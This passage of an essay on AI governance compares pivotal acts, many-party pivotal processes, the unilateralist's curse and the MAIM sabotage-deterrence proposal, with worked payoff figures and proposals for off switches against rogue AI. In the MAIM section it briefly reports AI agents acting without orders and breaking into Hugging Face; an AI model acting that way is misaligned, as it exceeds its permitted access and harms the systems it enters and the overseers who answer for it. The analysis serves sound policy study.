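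Later events partly support Critch. In 2026 the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed the American and Chinese governments, which soon afterward agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Critch expected a demonstration to have roughly this effect. But neither government has agreed to limit how fast its companies develop AI.

### A process with many parties

Two months later, Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022). He still thought humanity needed to change course, but wanted many institutions to bring this about together. As a simplified example, he imagined an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with devices that would shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a "pivotal process" if several states and companies each designed, built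 or installed part of it in their own territory.

Critch thought this would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once. He also thought it would be more practical because nobody would keep raising alarm by planning to transform the world alone. He did not predict that it would succeed.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how scary these things are. His questions are fair, and a process involving many parties could be coercive. But if many states helped decide the answers, each would have less reason to fear that the system would be used against it.

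Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that a process would be too slow. He expected AGI to destroy the world within a few years of someone working out how to build it, unless a pivotal act or process finished first. Careful projects would already be slower than careless ones, and every extra committee would delay them further. He compared this to American regulators blocking Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the potential harm from bad tests but caused much more harm through the lack of testing.

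Bensinger also objected to making the idea of a pivotal act shameful. He argued that even someone who sees only a 10 percent chance that humanity will need one should want people to think it through carefully beforehand. This is a reasonable defence of open discussion, but it does not address Critch's worry about AI companies, because a rival has much more to fear from a developer that adopts the plan than from a writer who analyses it.

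Another commenter thought that talk of pivotal acts led people to overlook gradual improvements, such as persuading more AI developers each year to take safety seriously. This commenter gave planned pivotal acts a 2 to 5 percent chance of being the solution, and Bensinger gave pivotal processes the same odds. They disagreed partly about how suddenly AI would become dangerous. If the change happens in one jump, unprepared institutions will have little time to organise.

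The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, now favours something closer to a many-party process. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for MIRI, proposes that countries build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments could agree to build the switch even if they don't yet want a halt. Preparing early in this way is one answer to Bensinger's worry but does not remove it, because countries would still have to agree to use the switch in time. Barnett and Scher also concede that the proposal would be difficult to implement.

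### The unilateralist's curse

A well-intentioned group could wrongly conclude that the world needs a pivotal act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this kind of mistake becomes more likely as more parties become able to act. For example, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

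The problem resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. When several parties can each act alone, the one most optimistic about the action decides for everyone whether it happens.

Suppose an action is harmful, but each party has a 10 percent chance of misjudging it as good. If five parties judge independently, the chance that all of them get it right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. That leaves about a 41 percent chance that at least one acts.

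| Parties able to act | Chance that at least one misjudges the action as good | Chance that a majority does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 5 | 41% | 1% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.1% |

AI developers are not fully independent, since they read the same research and hire from one another. They will often be right or wrong together, which lowers the figures in the middle column. If they all always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 10 percent however many developers there were. But shared mistakes also make a majority vote less reliable.

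Everyone in the model wants what is best for the world, so developers cannot safely trust a rival with a decision like this just because they know it is sincere. They would also have to trust its judgement, and a costly signal does little to show that its judgement is good.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the parties share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although this may be impossible if the information is itself dangerous, and the parties may still disagree afterwards. They also suggest that a party can correct for the curse on its own. Before acting, it should ask what it would believe if everyone else in its position had considered the question and decided against acting, because its decision only makes a difference in that case. In one version of their model, if there are two parties, each should act only if its estimate of the benefit is more than about half the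 size of a typical error. If there are four, the estimate should exceed the full size of a typical error.

Alternatively, the parties can keep their own opinions but let the group decide by following existing laws or holding a vote. If they cannot communicate, each can ask itself how a vote would go. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming.

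A vote raises the question of who should take part. Polling only the few companies able to carry out a pivotal act would exclude nearly everyone the act would affect. It would also bias the result towards acting, because it would exclude anyone who had decided early on that such a capability was too dangerous to develop.

The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block something good. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, for example. If a good joint pause needs the consent of five developers, and each has a 10 percent chance of misjudging it as bad, there is a 41 percent chance that someone blocks it. Critch's process has this problem, and so does any company that will pause only if all its leading competitors do. An agreement that takes effect once most developers have joined is harder to block, although it leaves the members more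 exposed to those who stay out.

The historical evidence for the curse is mixed. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among the officials with access to the papers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. But people may remember the mavericks' successes better than their failures, and society could recover from most of those failures. It might not recover from a failed pivotal act, because that would involve both an extremely powerful AI and an attack on other countries' property.

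*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in every kind of agent. A party that allows for its own fallibility will act more cautiously and can avoid much of the problem. This is reassuring only if every party able to act is this careful.

The unilateralist's curse means that a group should demand much stronger evidence before acting alone than it would if nobody else had faced the same choice. It does not show that Yudkowsky is wrong, because if a pivotal act were the only way to prevent extinction, the danger would be that nobody carried it out.

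### Deterring rivals with the threat of sabotage

Governments have more ways to stop a rival than companies do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that states will threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects. If a rival builds a highly capable AI and loses control of it, every country is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate the others, so other states have a reason to stop the project in either case. Once every state understands this, the threat of sabotage should deter them from trying to dominate one another.

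This proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, several states would restrain one another, whereas a pivotal act would leave one group in charge.

A threat of sabotage can work between states that do not trust each other's promises. Suppose state B gets a payoff of 4 if it and state A both restrain themselves, 5 if it secretly carries on while A restrains itself, and 0 if A sabotages its project. If A has a 30 percent chance of discovering and stopping a secret project, carrying on gives B an average of 3.5, so B does better by restraining itself.

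But B must also trust A not to attack if B complies. If there is a 20 percent chance that A will sabotage B anyway, through error or opportunism, restraint is worth only 3.2 to B and carrying on becomes the better choice. Such an error could start with AI agents acting without orders, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. A government that suffered a similar attack might well blame a rival state.

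The threat also gives states a reason to hide their AI work whether or not they are cheating. If B cheats and hides its project well enough to cut the chance of discovery from 30 to 10 percent, cheating is worth 4.5, more than it could ever get by complying. If B complies but fears a mistaken attack, hiding its data centres might cut that risk from 20 to 5 percent and raise the value of complying from 3.2 to 3.8. B would then be equally secretive in both cases, and A could not tell whether it was cheating.

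Barnett and Scher identify the same weakness. They think the arrangement is stable only if states can see each other's projects clearly and disrupt them. Security at the main projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI, but weak enough for rival governments to get in. That may be possible while training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but it could change. They rate the risk of war as high.

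Inspectors could improve visibility, but a state that expects sabotage may not want them, because what they learn could also help an attacker. Khrushchev similarly feared that nuclear inspections would reveal Soviet weakness. Secrecy also has other causes. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons laboratories when nobody was threatening to attack them.

Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond when someone crosses it, and that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford argues that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas an AI project advances gradually, so two governments may disagree about when it has become intolerable. One might continue,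 believing it was still well short of the line, while the other prepared to strike.

Wildeford and others have also questioned whether governments would have the foresight to act against a rival in time. In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja responded that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI, that military cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to the stakes as American ones. These points give good reason to expect states to prepare for sabotage, but do not show that states would agree on when to use it.

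Commentators disagree more sharply about whether the threat is legitimate. AI Frontiers quotes a RAND assessment of the proposal, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), as calling the threat "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers replies that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because a state that pursues dominance through superintelligence can be seen as committing an act of war. But China could make the same argument about an American government that boasts of its lead and refuses to slow down, and the United States would be very unlikely to accept Chinese sabotage as self-defence.

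A threat of sabotage could still support an agreement if the two sides agreed on its terms. They would have to define a violation, let each other check for one, and promise not to attack a project that stayed within the limits. The threat would then resemble the jointly drafted penalty that Chae finds much less damaging to trust than one side's private plan. Barnett and Scher ask how states could move from threats to a verified agreement, and suggest studying credible promises of non-aggression and ways to share AI's benefits. Nobody has worked out how to make such a promise credible while both sides remain able to attack.

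RAND researchers have proposed relying less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends combining mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, focus on resilience. They argue that states race because they expect whoever builds AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, so a country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to race, or to attack the rival before it succeeded.

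In the game between A and B, resilience raises the payoff of 0 that a developer gets when it holds back and the other does not, so the developer needs less trust to hold back. A country can also build resilience alone without threatening anyone, provided its rivals do not mistake its defences for preparations to attack. Resilience does much less about the danger that worries Yudkowsky, because defences that let a country survive a rival's success may not protect it from an AI that nobody controls.
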